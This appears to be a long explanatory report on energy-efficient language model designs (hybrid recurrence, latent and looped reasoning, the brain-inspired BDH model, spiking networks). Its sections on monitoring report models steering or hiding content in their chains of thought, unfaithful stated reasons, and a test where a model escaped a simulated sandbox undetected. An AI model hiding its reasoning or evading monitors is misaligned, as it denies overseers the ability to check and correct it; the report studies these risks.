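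Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) separated the two memories more completely in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1 read a text, then deleted either the attention cache or the recurrent state before asking a question. The models kept 64 to 98% of their accuracy at looking up items when they had only the cache, but got none right when they had only the recurrent state.

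Following instructions, by contrast, depended on the recurrent state. After "Answer only in French", a model with only the recurrent state replied in French, while a model with only the cache replied in English even though it could name the requested language. Because deleting a memory puts a model in an unnatural condition, the researchers also combined the cache from one text with the state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer took its facts from the first text and its language from the second.

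A persona or instruction from early in a conversation could keep shaping replies through the recurrent state, and monitoring that only maps what the attention layers read when the model replies might miss it.

The division isn't absolute. When Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, the odds of the model answering with the new fact rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 in four of seven hybrids. Like other probes, theirs could detect information that the model couldn't use. In two-step questions, such as finding a ball by first working out who owns it, a linear probe could still read the owner's name after the model could no longer use it.

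### Reading the state itself

Ordinary sparse autoencoders describe vectors, but each token changes the state by a matrix, kᵀv. Young built an autoencoder whose dictionary entries have the same form, with a key side and a value side, so each entry takes 256 numbers instead of the 16,384 in a full matrix. To test the entries, Young either replaced the model's own update with one or deleted the update. In a Qwen model with 0.8 billion weights, replacement kept the predictions closer to the original than deletion did 92.4% of the time.

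Beating deletion is an easy test, and the method did not scale well. In one tested head of the 4-billion-weight version, replacement beat deletion only 48% of the time, no better than chance. When Young retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, fewer than 1% of the individual entries reappeared. Tools for interpreting the state are much less developed than those for the residual stream.

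Compression adds to the difficulty by destroying the record of where information came from. In the example with overlapping keys, S had the rows (2, 2.8) and (0, 2.4). A model would hold the same matrix after storing (2, 2.8) under (1, 0) and (0, 2.4) under (0, 1), so nobody could tell from the matrix alone which pair of memories had produced it. An attention cache keeps a separate entry for each token, so researchers can ask how much each one contributed.

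They can partly recover this record by running the text again, but a monitor that saved only the state can't do this. Once they have every key, value and fading factor, they can follow each token's update through the later steps and calculate its weight in the current output. For the simple rule, that weight is q_t · k_s. The weights resemble an attention map, except that they can be negative and don't have to add up to 1.

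A fixed-size memory also has advantages. A probe on the state takes the same number of inputs after ten tokens or a million, and a lab can save, compare or swap a layer's whole memory in one operation. But in K3 the memory holds more than ten million numbers per request on each GPU, and researchers still have to examine the growing cache of the 24 attention layers.

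## Models that reason without writing words

Hybrid models use less energy per token, but they still write as many reasoning tokens. Latent reasoning could reduce that number by letting a model carry out intermediate steps in its activations instead of in text. Unlike the designs covered so far, it would also remove the text that chain-of-thought monitors read.

### What a written step costs

A model has to run its whole network for every token it writes, including words like "so" and "the" that add nothing to the calculation. In Chung and colleagues' tests of Qwen 3 32B, 7,035 tokens took 2,192 joules, or 0.31 joules each.

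Writing also discards information. A vector of 7,168 numbers, the length DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses, takes up about 115,000 bits at 16 bits per number. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 130,000 conveys at most 17 bits. The model can recover some of the rest from the stored keys and values when it processes later tokens, but information in a transformer only moves upward through the layers. If a model computes a result in layer 50, layer 1 can't use it until the model has written it as a token and read it back.

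Leaving out the words would save little energy by itself. A model that produced 7,035 vectors instead of 7,035 tokens would still run its network 7,035 times, and would skip only the last matrix, which holds a few percent of a large model's weights. The saving depends on how many tokens each vector can replace. If 6,400 of the 7,035 tokens were reasoning and each vector replaced ten of them, the model would need 1,275 passes. At the same energy per pass, it would use about 400 joules, a saving of 82%.

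### Feeding the vector back

Hao and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), in 2024. It works like this:

1. The model reads the question, followed by a marker that opens the reasoning.
2. The program takes the vector that the last layer produces and uses it as the next input, where a word's vector would normally go.
3. It repeats this a fixed number of times.
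4. After a closing marker, the model writes its answer in words.

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) gives the general form as

h_t = F(E(x), e_1, …, e_t)

e_{t+1} = g(h_t)

where x is the question, E turns tokens into vectors, and F is the transformer's output at the last position. The function g either leaves that output unchanged or applies a small learned adjustment.

An ordinary model isn't trained on such inputs, so it has to learn to use them. Coconut's training starts with written solutions and gradually replaces the written steps with vectors. CODI, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains one model as both teacher and student. The teacher writes out its reasoning, while the student produces a fixed number of vectors and then answers. Training rewards the student for a correct answer and for matching the teacher's activations just before the answer. This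 pushes the student toward the state that the written steps led to, but doesn't require it to take the same steps.

A vector can also represent several options at once. At a fork in a maze, it can combine both corridors, while a written solution has to name one first. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, credits Coconut with searching several paths in parallel this way. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites evidence that such reasoning can beat written reasoning on tasks that require backtracking.

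Results on other tasks are weaker. *Why Limit the Residual Stream to Layers and Not Tokens?* tested Coconut with GPT-2 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Coconut got 10.4% exactly right, compared with 11.0% for written reasoning. On grade-school math, its performance fell as training replaced more of the written steps. The researchers think the model loses facts because each pass overwrites the previous intermediate state. Adding a separate memory for those facts improved the results. GPT-2 is very small by current standards, so these scores are weak evidence of what a frontier model could do.

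Coconut also makes poor use of GPUs during training. When a solution is in text, every token is available in advance, so the GPU can process them all at once. Each Coconut vector depends on the one before, so the GPU has to compute them one at a time.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, does extra computation before producing the next token by running the current token's vector through the same block of layers repeatedly. Each pass uses the same weights and takes the previous pass's output as its input. After the last pass, the model produces a token as usual. Unlike linear attention, which carries a state from one token to the next, looping carries a state between passes over the same token.

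Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues released in 2025, showed that this could work in a language model of moderate size. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), it has 3.5 billion weights and can run up to 50 loops, at which point it does as much computation as a 50-billion-weight model. Later models use fewer loops. Raschka, who writes about language model design, describes two of them. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, because its developers found that a third pass added too little to justify the extra computation. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the gains from extra loops as unreliable.

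Raschka explains that looping itself saves only the memory that holds the weights. Two passes through 22 layers take as much arithmetic as one pass through 44, and they normally need as large a key-value cache. Looping is nonetheless often presented as a way to save computation. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50 to 90% less computing power.

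The energy for reading weights doesn't fall either, at least on a GPU. Ouro's weights fill about 2.6 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, far more than the chip's cache can hold, so the chip must fetch them again on every loop. At the H100's energy per bit, four loops take about 1 joule per token for a single request, the same as an ordinary model with four times as many layers. A chip with enough memory beside its computing units to hold the looped layers would avoid most of these fetches.

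Looping can still save energy if it makes the written reasoning shorter. *One Model to Loop Them All* (2026) tested this with Koi-4B, a model with about 4 billion weights that can run one to four loops. The scores below are estimates on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines many benchmarks. The last column is an upper limit that assumes the loop contains the whole network.

| Loops | Score | Tokens written, relative to one loop | Computation per answer, at most |
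|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 26 | 78% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 28 | 71% | 2.1 |
| 4 | 29 | 67% | 2.7 |

The model wrote a third less and scored much higher, but the shorter answers didn't make up for the extra passes. With two loops, Koi-4B beat Qwen3.5-9B, which has more than twice as many weights and does slightly more arithmetic per token. It only tied with Gemma4-26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 4 billion weights per token and so does roughly half as much arithmetic as Koi-4B. Mixture-of-experts models save energy by using more memory, while looped models do nearly the reverse. That makes looping attractive for phones, which don't have enough memory for hundreds of experts.

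Koi-4B still writes out its reasoning, but it writes less. The most successful looped models only partly replace written reasoning, and the evidence that a model can reason without writing anything out comes from much smaller systems and narrower tasks.

### Does any frontier model do this?

The public evidence concerns OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's published documents don't settle whether Astra uses recurrent depth. Two days before the release, The Information reported that it did, citing an anonymous source who knew about the model's development. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny the report. Pachocki said that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

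Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra is looped, but points out that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers. Kahn reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, but the statements by Pachocki that Kahn quotes don't mention looping. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) refers to "architectural changes" without describing them.

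If the report is right, Astra is a cautious example. A model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 can take only a limited number of steps before it has to write something down. Astra also writes a chain of thought. Several experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

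Companies have a second commercial reason to hide reasoning. Rivals who obtain a model's chain of thought can train their own models on it, which they can't do with steps the model never writes.

### What monitors would lose

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). The paper argues that models that think in human language give people a unique opportunity to check their reasoning for signs of intent to misbehave. It accepts that such monitoring misses some misbehavior, but warns that the opportunity might be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

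Tomek Korbak explained the argument in a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025). He said monitoring works because transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and because models are bad at suppressing information in that reasoning even when told to. Korbak listed four threats to monitoring. The text could drift away from readable English, training could put direct pressure on it, training on other outputs could change it indirectly, or developers could adopt designs that reason in latent space. He called the last "probably most worrying". Latent reasoning removes the need to write the text, whereas the other three threats make it less reliable.

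Pachocki co-wrote the paper. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the European Union's code of practice for AI models calls for what the paper requested to be filed with the EU's AI Office.

*Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reported that in OpenAI's tests, monitoring a model's written reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. For example, when an experiment fails, a monitor that sees only the result can't easily tell whether the model lacked the ability or deliberately did poor work to sabotage it.

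### Written reasoning is already less informative

OpenAI found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's tests, a second model read Astra's chain of thought and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. Astra was harder to monitor mostly because it wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty. When it wrote longer ones, it was almost as easy to monitor as Sol, though in a few tests it gave a reason that seemed unrelated to the hint, even though the hint had changed its answer.

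Astra also had much more control over what it wrote. OpenAI gave models problems and instructions for their reasoning text, such as avoiding certain words. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. When asked to identify an official while thinking about anything else, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. Before Astra, OpenAI had described models' lack of such control as good in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

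OpenAI did not find that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. When a task was too hard to do without writing, Astra still wrote out the relevant steps. The danger therefore depends on how much a model can do without writing, which is growing quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this by having models answer math problems without writing out any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

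Researchers disagree about how much of this is due to architecture. Gizmodo reports that Korbak, then at OpenAI, attributed Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence rather than to changes in its design. In the system card, OpenAI says only that it is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the increase in *control* over the chain of thought. It doesn't say the same about Astra's ability to work without one. Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that some architectural changes improve models' ability to work without a chain of thought, and that better text prediction before any reasoning training does too. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with text prediction.

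Both explanations fit what OpenAI saw. Koi-4B wrote less when it looped more, and a model that has learned more in training would also need fewer written steps. Outsiders can't tell the two apart without knowing Astra's design. But if better training alone has this effect, banning latent reasoning would slow the loss of monitorability without stopping it.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) supports this more general worry. The institute tested models before their release and found that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening. According to the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), some were weakening faster than AISI had expected. Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up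 over tens of thousands of words.

In another test, AISI told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos refused in 64% of all runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. The result still gives some idea of how a monitor might perform without access to a model's reasoning.

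Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing" and proposed combining it with monitors that read activations. In the system card, OpenAI promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model is aligned, but did not say what the limit is. Developers may also be able to reverse some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning text that was informative about their final output, which improved monitorability in all three of the deliberately degraded models they tested. This method can't be used when a model reasons in vectors, because there is no reasoning text to reward.

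### Decoding the hidden steps

Most interpretability tools still work on latent reasoning. Coconut and looped models run on ordinary GPUs with fixed weights, so researchers can still copy activations, change them and repeat a run. They lose only the written reasoning, and the simplest substitute for it is the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to a vector from the middle of a computation to see which words the vector is closest to. If a hidden step stands for "14", the lens might rank "14" near the top.

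Researchers gave Huginn arithmetic problems and tracked how highly the lens ranked the intermediate and final results as the loops went on. They found limited evidence of readable step-by-step reasoning. The results also depended on which layer of the loop they examined and which decoding method they used, so a step could look readable with one method but not another. Adding loops helped only slightly, and Huginn stayed well behind models that wrote their steps. The experiment therefore can't show whether a looped model that reasoned well would be just as hard to read.

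Decoding worked better on CODI, in a much simpler setting. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) trained a tiny three-layer model on chains of arithmetic in which every intermediate value is known. Each step multiplies the previous value by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. With the inputs 7, 9 and 4, the chain starts at 7. The first step gives 7 × 9 + 1 = 64, which leaves 14, and the second gives 14 × 4 + 1 = 57, which leaves 7.

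On two-step problems like this one, the logit lens showed the intermediate value (14 here) at all six hidden positions, and linear probes read it with near certainty. Liang and Pan then tested whether the model used the value. They changed the second input, which made the answer wrong, and patched in activations from a correct run. Patching at the marker that opens the reasoning could restore every answer. Patching at the first hidden position restored around 80%, and patching at the second restored around 70% in the earlier layers. Patching at later positions restored none, so a monitor reading those positions would have found the correct value even though it no longer affected the answer.

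On three-step problems, the model formed both intermediate values. With four or more steps, Liang and Pan could reliably decode only the last one or two. The model had probably found a shortcut. Multiplying by 10 and taking the remainder after dividing by 50, for example, gives the same result for ten different starting values. Because information is lost this way, the early steps often have little effect on the answer and the model can ignore them. When the divisor was prime, no information was lost unless an input was zero, so all the steps mattered. Accuracy then fell, and Liang and Pan could no longer decode the intermediate values.

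When a decoder finds only two of five steps, the other three may be hidden or may never have happened. Written reasoning has a similar problem, since a model can write steps it didn't use. But a person can at least check whether a written argument makes sense, and a few decoded numbers don't provide an argument to check.

Other researchers want to build readability into the design. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) trains a model that reasons about images in vectors, with one objective for the answer and another for a written explanation based on the same vectors. Writing explanations only on request could preserve much of the energy saving. But the explanation would still be a separate output, and a model could learn to write a plausible one that left out what actually decided the answer. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) instead looks for signs of misaligned reasoning in the vectors,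 which doesn't require the model to describe its reasoning honestly. But researchers would need reliable examples of such reasoning to train the detector, and written chains of thought are now one of the main sources of those examples.

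## Dragon Hatchling, a language model designed after the brain

A monitor could work without written reasoning if people could read a model's internal state directly. Pathway, an AI company in Palo Alto, California, claims to have designed a language model that makes this possible by borrowing several features of the brain. *The Dragon Hatchling* (Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues, 2025) presents the model, called BDH, as a link between the transformer and the brain. In August 2026 the company published results for a successor that solves visual puzzles without writing any reasoning.

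### Synapses as short-term memory

BDH is a graph of neurons joined by connections. Each neuron's activation is zero or positive, and most are zero for any one token. Some connections stay fixed after training, like the weights of other language models. The rest, called synapses, hold the model's short-term memory. They start at zero and change as the model reads.

The rule for changing them comes from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection strengthens when activity in one neuron leads to activity in another. Each BDH layer works with two lists of activations, x and y, which have one entry per neuron. Without some normalization steps, the equations are

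x = x′ + ReLU(G_x y′)

y = ReLU(G_y σ x) ⊙ x

σ_new = u(σ + y′xᵀ)

Here x′ and y′ are the lists from the previous layer, G_x and G_y hold the fixed connections, and σ holds the layer's synapses. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The number u is slightly below 1 and makes old memories fade, though some versions rotate them instead. For each token, a layer goes through four steps:

1. Activity spreads from y′ through the fixed connections G_x. Some connections excite and others inhibit, and ReLU removes the signal wherever inhibition is stronger.
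2. The active neurons in x send signals through the synapses to neurons that the earlier text linked with them.
3. Those signals pass through G_y. Only neurons that are active in x can be active in y.
4. The synapse between neurons i and j gains y′_i × x_j, so it strengthens only if both neurons are active.

Suppose neuron i has an activation of 0.5 in y′ and neuron j has an activation of 0.4 in x. The strength of the synapse between them rises by 0.2. If u is 0.99, this increase shrinks to about 0.12 after 50 tokens. If neuron j is then active at 0.4 again, the increase adds about 0.05 to the signal it sends to neuron i.

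This is a form of linear attention in which x is both the key and the query and y′ is the value. The main difference is the length of the keys. A key in Kimi K3 has 128 entries, while one in BDH has tens of thousands, nearly all zero. Two such keys share few active neurons, so memories interfere less with each other. Kosowski and colleagues prove that a memory of this kind with n neurons can keep roughly √n facts distinct in each layer, and up to about n if the facts are mostly unrelated. For 32,768 neurons, that is between 180 and 33,000 facts, ignoring logarithmic factors.

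### An equivalent form for GPUs

Pathway has not trained the graph directly. With 32,768 neurons, each set of connections could have over a billion entries. The company instead trained a version called BDH-GPU, in which all messages between neurons pass through a short vector v of 256 numbers:

v = norm(E y′)

x = x′ + ReLU(D_x v)

y = ReLU(D_y norm(ρx)) ⊙ x

ρ_new = u(ρ + v xᵀ)

The matrix E compresses the neurons' activity to 256 numbers, and D_x and D_y expand it again. These three matrices have 3 × 32,768 × 256, or about 25 million, weights. Every layer uses the same weights, so BDH is also a looped model. Its memory ρ stores 256 numbers for each neuron instead of one for each pair of neurons.

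The two versions compute the same thing, apart from the normalization, if G_x equals D_x E, G_y equals D_y E and a synapse connects every pair of neurons. The graph is therefore one way to describe what BDH-GPU does. All the experiments used BDH-GPU.

To see what the graph looks like, Kosowski and colleagues multiplied D_x by E in a trained model and examined a section with 8,192 neurons. They kept the strongest 46,820 of its 67 million connections. The neurons formed clusters, and a few had far more connections than the rest, as is typical of brain networks. The researchers had not trained the model to develop this structure.

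### Text prediction and energy

Pathway says that BDH rivals the GPT-2 architecture at 10 million to 1 billion weights. In the scaling test it describes in most detail, BDH and a GPT-2-style transformer learned to predict and translate transcripts of the European Parliament, one byte at a time, at sizes from 25 million to 800 million weights. A version of BDH with extra gates matched the transformer at every size tested.

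GPT-2 is an old design, and the training text was only 380 megabytes. The largest models had about twice as many weights as the text had bytes, so the test provides little evidence of how BDH would learn from the much larger datasets used to train frontier models.

Comparing models with equal numbers of weights also favors BDH, because a transformer uses each weight once per token, while BDH with eight layers uses each weight eight times. Sparse activity could reduce the number of uses. Kosowski and colleagues report that about 5% of neurons are active for a given token, although they give this figure for x in one place and for y in another. They did not penalize activity during training. In a separate test, a model read an eight-letter word eight times in a row. In one layer, 4 to 7.5% of the entries in y were active while the word was new, and about 2.5% once it was repeating.

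As in other models with sparse activations, a GPU could skip the weights of inactive neurons, but it has to multiply by all of D_x to find out which neurons are active. Even if the GPU skipped every inactive neuron's weights elsewhere, an eight-layer BDH would do nearly three times as much arithmetic per weight as a transformer.

The memory is a bigger obstacle in a data center. Each layer stores as many numbers as one of the three weight matrices, so eight layers store 8/3 times as many numbers as the model has weights. A BDH with 70 billion weights would need 187 gigabytes for every conversation at 8 bits per number. The cache of the 70-billion-weight transformer in the first section's example would reach that size only after 1.1 million tokens. With or without batching, reading the 5% of the memory that the active neurons use would take about 0.9 joules per token on an H100, compared with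 0.15 joules for the transformer's cache at 10,000 tokens.

A chip that kept each neuron's memory beside the circuits that use it could avoid most of this energy use. Pathway lists neuromorphic chips among the hardware that could run the graph version, but its paper contains no energy measurements for any chip.

### The currency synapse

The main evidence that people can read BDH's memory comes from a model with 49,152 neurons, trained on parliamentary text in English, Spanish, Portuguese and French. Kosowski and colleagues recalculated the synapses in one part of its fifth layer and searched for synapses whose strength distinguished sentences about a concept from other sentences. They found one that strengthened when the text mentioned a currency and another that strengthened when it mentioned a country. The currency synapse responded to both the English "British Pound" and the French "livre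 sterling".

The researchers then had ChatGPT write 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that mentioned no currency. In a random pair with one sentence from each group, the currency sentence would produce the higher value about 95% of the time.

Luck doesn't explain this result, even though searching through many synapses can turn up a good match by chance. The part the researchers searched has at least 150 million pairs of neurons, but the paper gives the probability of such a separation by chance as less than 1 in 100 trillion. A chance match this good would be very unlikely even if they had tried every pair on these same 100 sentences.

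The currency synapse may not respond to currencies specifically. Sentences about currencies also tend to mention prices, trade and numbers, and a synapse that tracked money in general could pass the same test. The paper gives only examples for the country synapse. Because the researchers looked for the best matches, the experiment also can't show what share of synapses have a clear meaning. If only two synapses among hundreds of millions were readable, they would be of little use in understanding the whole memory.

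In a stricter test, researchers would randomly sample active synapses, describe each one using one set of texts, and check the description on another set. The second set would include near misses, such as a budget debate that mentions no currency. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested fixed weights in a similar way, and most of the weights failed, even in weight-sparse models.

The published experiment shows only a correlation, so the test would also have to show that the model uses the synapse. Researchers could remove one synapse's contribution while BDH translated a sentence about pounds, then check whether it got only the currency wrong. This is feasible because they can subtract approximately that contribution from ρ.

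Finally, researchers should run the same search on the GPT-2-style transformer. Cammarata's findings suggest that many ordinary neurons are already readable, so products of two neurons might be just as selective in the transformer. If they were, BDH's design would explain little of the selectivity found in BDH.

### What the compressed memory leaves out

BDH-GPU never stores the synapses that Pathway's researchers examined. In the model they used, each layer has 2.4 billion possible synapses, but its memory ρ contains only 12.6 million numbers, so nobody could recover the individual synapses from a saved copy of ρ. Later computation also depends on ρ, so it can't use one synapse entirely separately from the others. Compressing 49,152 neurons into 256 numbers also creates the conditions for superposition, even if each neuron has one clear meaning.

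Monitoring a synapse is easy if researchers already know which one to watch. A program can record the activations of the two neurons it connects and keep a running total of their product, which takes a few operations per token. The usual interpretability tools also work, so researchers might read x and y neuron by neuron and use a sparse autoencoder for v.

Another experiment gives some evidence that BDH's neurons work independently. Kosowski and colleagues trained an English–Spanish model, made two copies, and trained one further on French and the other on Portuguese. They then joined the copies by placing their neurons side by side and averaging the few remaining weights. Without more training, the joined model translated French into English almost as well as the French copy, with a prediction error of 0.40 compared with 0.36. From English into French, the error rose from 0.31 to 0.77,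 and the joined model mixed its languages, producing phrases such as "C'está uma declaração clare". The neurons kept much of their function when combined with neurons they hadn't been trained with, but the experiment doesn't show what any single neuron does.

### Solving puzzles without words

BDH-CQ, the successor, has 150 million weights. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (*BDH-CQ*, 2026) tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles made of colored grids. Each puzzle gives a few examples of an input and its output, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the input has two panels, and the output marks the cells that are filled in both.

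The model handles the examples and the new grid in separate stages:

S_k = U(S_{k−1}, D_k)

H_{r+1} = F(H_r, S_K)

The model first reads the K examples, and each example D_k updates the memory S. It then loads the new grid into a workspace H and runs the same computation F on it repeatedly, reading from the finished memory each time. After the last pass, it converts H into an output grid. The weights don't change during this process, and the model outputs nothing before the final grid.

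BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public evaluation tasks, or 29.5%, with two attempts allowed per task. Pathway calculates that each task cost $0.0007, based on 0.85 seconds on an NVIDIA H200 GPU at $3 an hour. Two earlier small models that also reason in loops cost $1.48 and $1.76 per task because they had to train on each task's examples. BDH-CQ puts those examples in its memory instead.

The same paper's comparison of effort settings gives a much higher cost for the same score. The energy figures below assume that the GPU draws 700 watts throughout and that the $3 rate applies to every row.

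| Result in the paper | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Energy per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline result | 118 | $0.00070 | 600 J |
| Minimum effort | 111 | $0.00088 | 740 J |
| Standard effort | 118 | $0.00265 | 2,200 J |

Engdahl and colleagues don't explain the difference. At the higher figure, one puzzle would take about as much energy as one written reasoning answer from Qwen 3 32B in Chung and colleagues' tests, though the tasks differed.

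For comparison, the paper cites OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on its low setting, which scored 34.2% at $0.040 per task, or 57 times the headline cost. OpenAI then cut Luna's price by 80%, which reduced the ratio to 11. Both ratios compare Pathway's hardware cost with the price OpenAI charges customers. Luna is also a general-purpose model, while Pathway trained BDH-CQ only on puzzles of this kind.

In its announcement, Pathway attributes the saving to reasoning without text, and says the cost of written reasoning is "imposed by architecture, not by any law of intelligence." The model's small size probably matters more. With 600 joules, a transformer with 150 million weights could read them all from memory about 40,000 times, enough to write a very long chain of thought. The paper doesn't compare BDH-CQ with a model of the same size that writes out its steps.

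### A readable design, studied from outside

Pathway promoted BDH as a model whose state people can read, but Engdahl and colleagues studied BDH-CQ almost entirely through its answers. They built new puzzles that varied one source of difficulty at a time. When sorting colored bars by height, the model was nearly perfect with up to five bars but got 1 of 24 outputs right with eight. It got 13 of 24 right when one of the examples also had eight bars.

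The researchers also tested BDH-CQ on ConceptARC, which groups puzzles by concept and gives three test grids for each puzzle. On 52 of the 160 puzzles, the model solved one or two of the grids but not all three. The training data included ConceptARC, so the test didn't measure performance on unfamiliar material, but it shows that the model often failed to apply one rule consistently.

The paper acknowledges that answers alone can't show why a model gave them. A model that found the right rule but applied it incompletely could produce the same grid as one that applied a narrower rule perfectly. Written reasoning would at least have included a rule to check, even if the model had not followed it.

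The synapse experiment helps only partly with this. Synapses hold associations from material the model has already read, which corresponds to S in BDH-CQ, while the repeated computation takes place in H. Someone who could read S perfectly might learn which shapes and colors the examples had linked, but not what the model concluded from them. Researchers would need probes and patching experiments on H at each pass to find that out, and the paper reports none.

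Outsiders can't fill this gap, because Pathway keeps the dimensions and update rules of BDH-CQ secret. Evaluators from Bielik AI and New York University reproduced the 29.5% score, but they had no access to the weights and also co-authored the paper. Pathway has, however, published the code for the original BDH.

BDH-CQ does meet one basic condition for interpretability experiments. When the researchers repeated a request exactly, it gave the same answer. But when they relabeled the puzzles and grouped them differently, 38 of 480 first answers changed, so an experimenter would have to keep the whole request the same, not just the puzzle.

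There is little evidence on larger models. Engdahl and colleagues say that early experiments with 1 to 600 billion weights followed the same kind of scaling laws as transformers, but publish no data from them. Pathway plans to extend BDH-CQ to harder puzzles, language and mathematics. In *Pathway builds truly native reasoning model to solve LLM Sudoku stumbling blocks*, Computer Weekly quotes the company's case for systems that work "without verbalising every intermediate thought". The BDH-CQ paper leaves open the possibility that later versions will put some steps into words when people need to verify them.

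## Spiking language models and neuromorphic chips

Most of Dragon Hatchling's neurons are inactive for any one token, but the active ones still send ordinary numbers, and Pathway ran its experiments on GPUs. Neurons in a spiking neural network instead send pulses called spikes, as neurons in the brain do. Each neuron adds up its input over time and sends a spike only when the total crosses a threshold. A neuromorphic chip could save energy by staying idle between spikes. Researchers have converted language models with up to 76 billion weights into spiking networks, but they still run the largest ones on GPUs.

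### The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron

Most spiking networks use a simplified model of a brain cell called the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It stores one number, the membrane potential v, which changes with each input and gradually leaks away. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give a common version of the rule as

v_{t+1} = λ v_t − V s_t + x_{t+1}

s_t = 1 if v_t ≥ V, and 0 otherwise

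Here x is the input, V is the threshold, and λ is a number below 1 that sets how quickly the potential leaks. When the neuron fires, s is 1 and the rule subtracts V from the potential. With λ = 0.9 and V = 1, a neuron that starts at zero behaves like this:

| Step | Input | Potential | Spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | no |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.14 | yes |
| 3 | 0 | 0.03 | no |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.62 | no |
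| 5 | 0 | 0.56 | no |

Because of the leak, the neuron responds to the timing of its input as well as the amount. If a second input of 0.6 arrives three steps after the first, the potential reaches 1.04 and the neuron fires. If it arrives four steps after, the potential reaches only 0.99 and the neuron does not fire.

Spikes also remove the need to multiply. In an ordinary network, a neuron multiplies each incoming activation by a weight. A spike is either present or absent, so the receiving neuron adds the weight when a spike arrives and does nothing otherwise.

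This neuron works poorly in a large language model. A spike conveys one bit, while an activation usually has 8 or 16. Pan and colleagues also found that the leak and the reset make training more complicated and less stable, and that a fixed threshold leaves many neurons silent or firing too much.

### Turning activations into spike counts

SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, avoids these problems by removing the leak and letting the threshold vary. For each list of activations x, the program computes

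V = mean(|x|) / k

n = round(x / V)

where n is the number of spikes each neuron should send and k is a constant, normally 3. Suppose four activations are 0.72, −0.31, 0.04 and 0.13. Their average size is 0.30, so the threshold is 0.1 and the counts are 7, −3, 0 and 1. A negative count means that the neuron sends negative spikes, which make the receiving neuron subtract the weight instead of adding it.

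If the weights are 5, 2, −1 and 4, the receiving neuron's sum is 5 × 7 − 2 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 33. Multiplying this by the threshold gives 3.3, close to the exact answer of 3.46. The chip could reach 33 by adding the first weight seven times, subtracting the second three times and adding the fourth once, which takes 11 spikes.

SpikingBrain's most efficient code needs only six, because it sends each count in binary, one digit per time step:

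1. In the first step, a spike counts as 1. The first, second and fourth neurons fire, giving 5 − 2 + 4 = 7.
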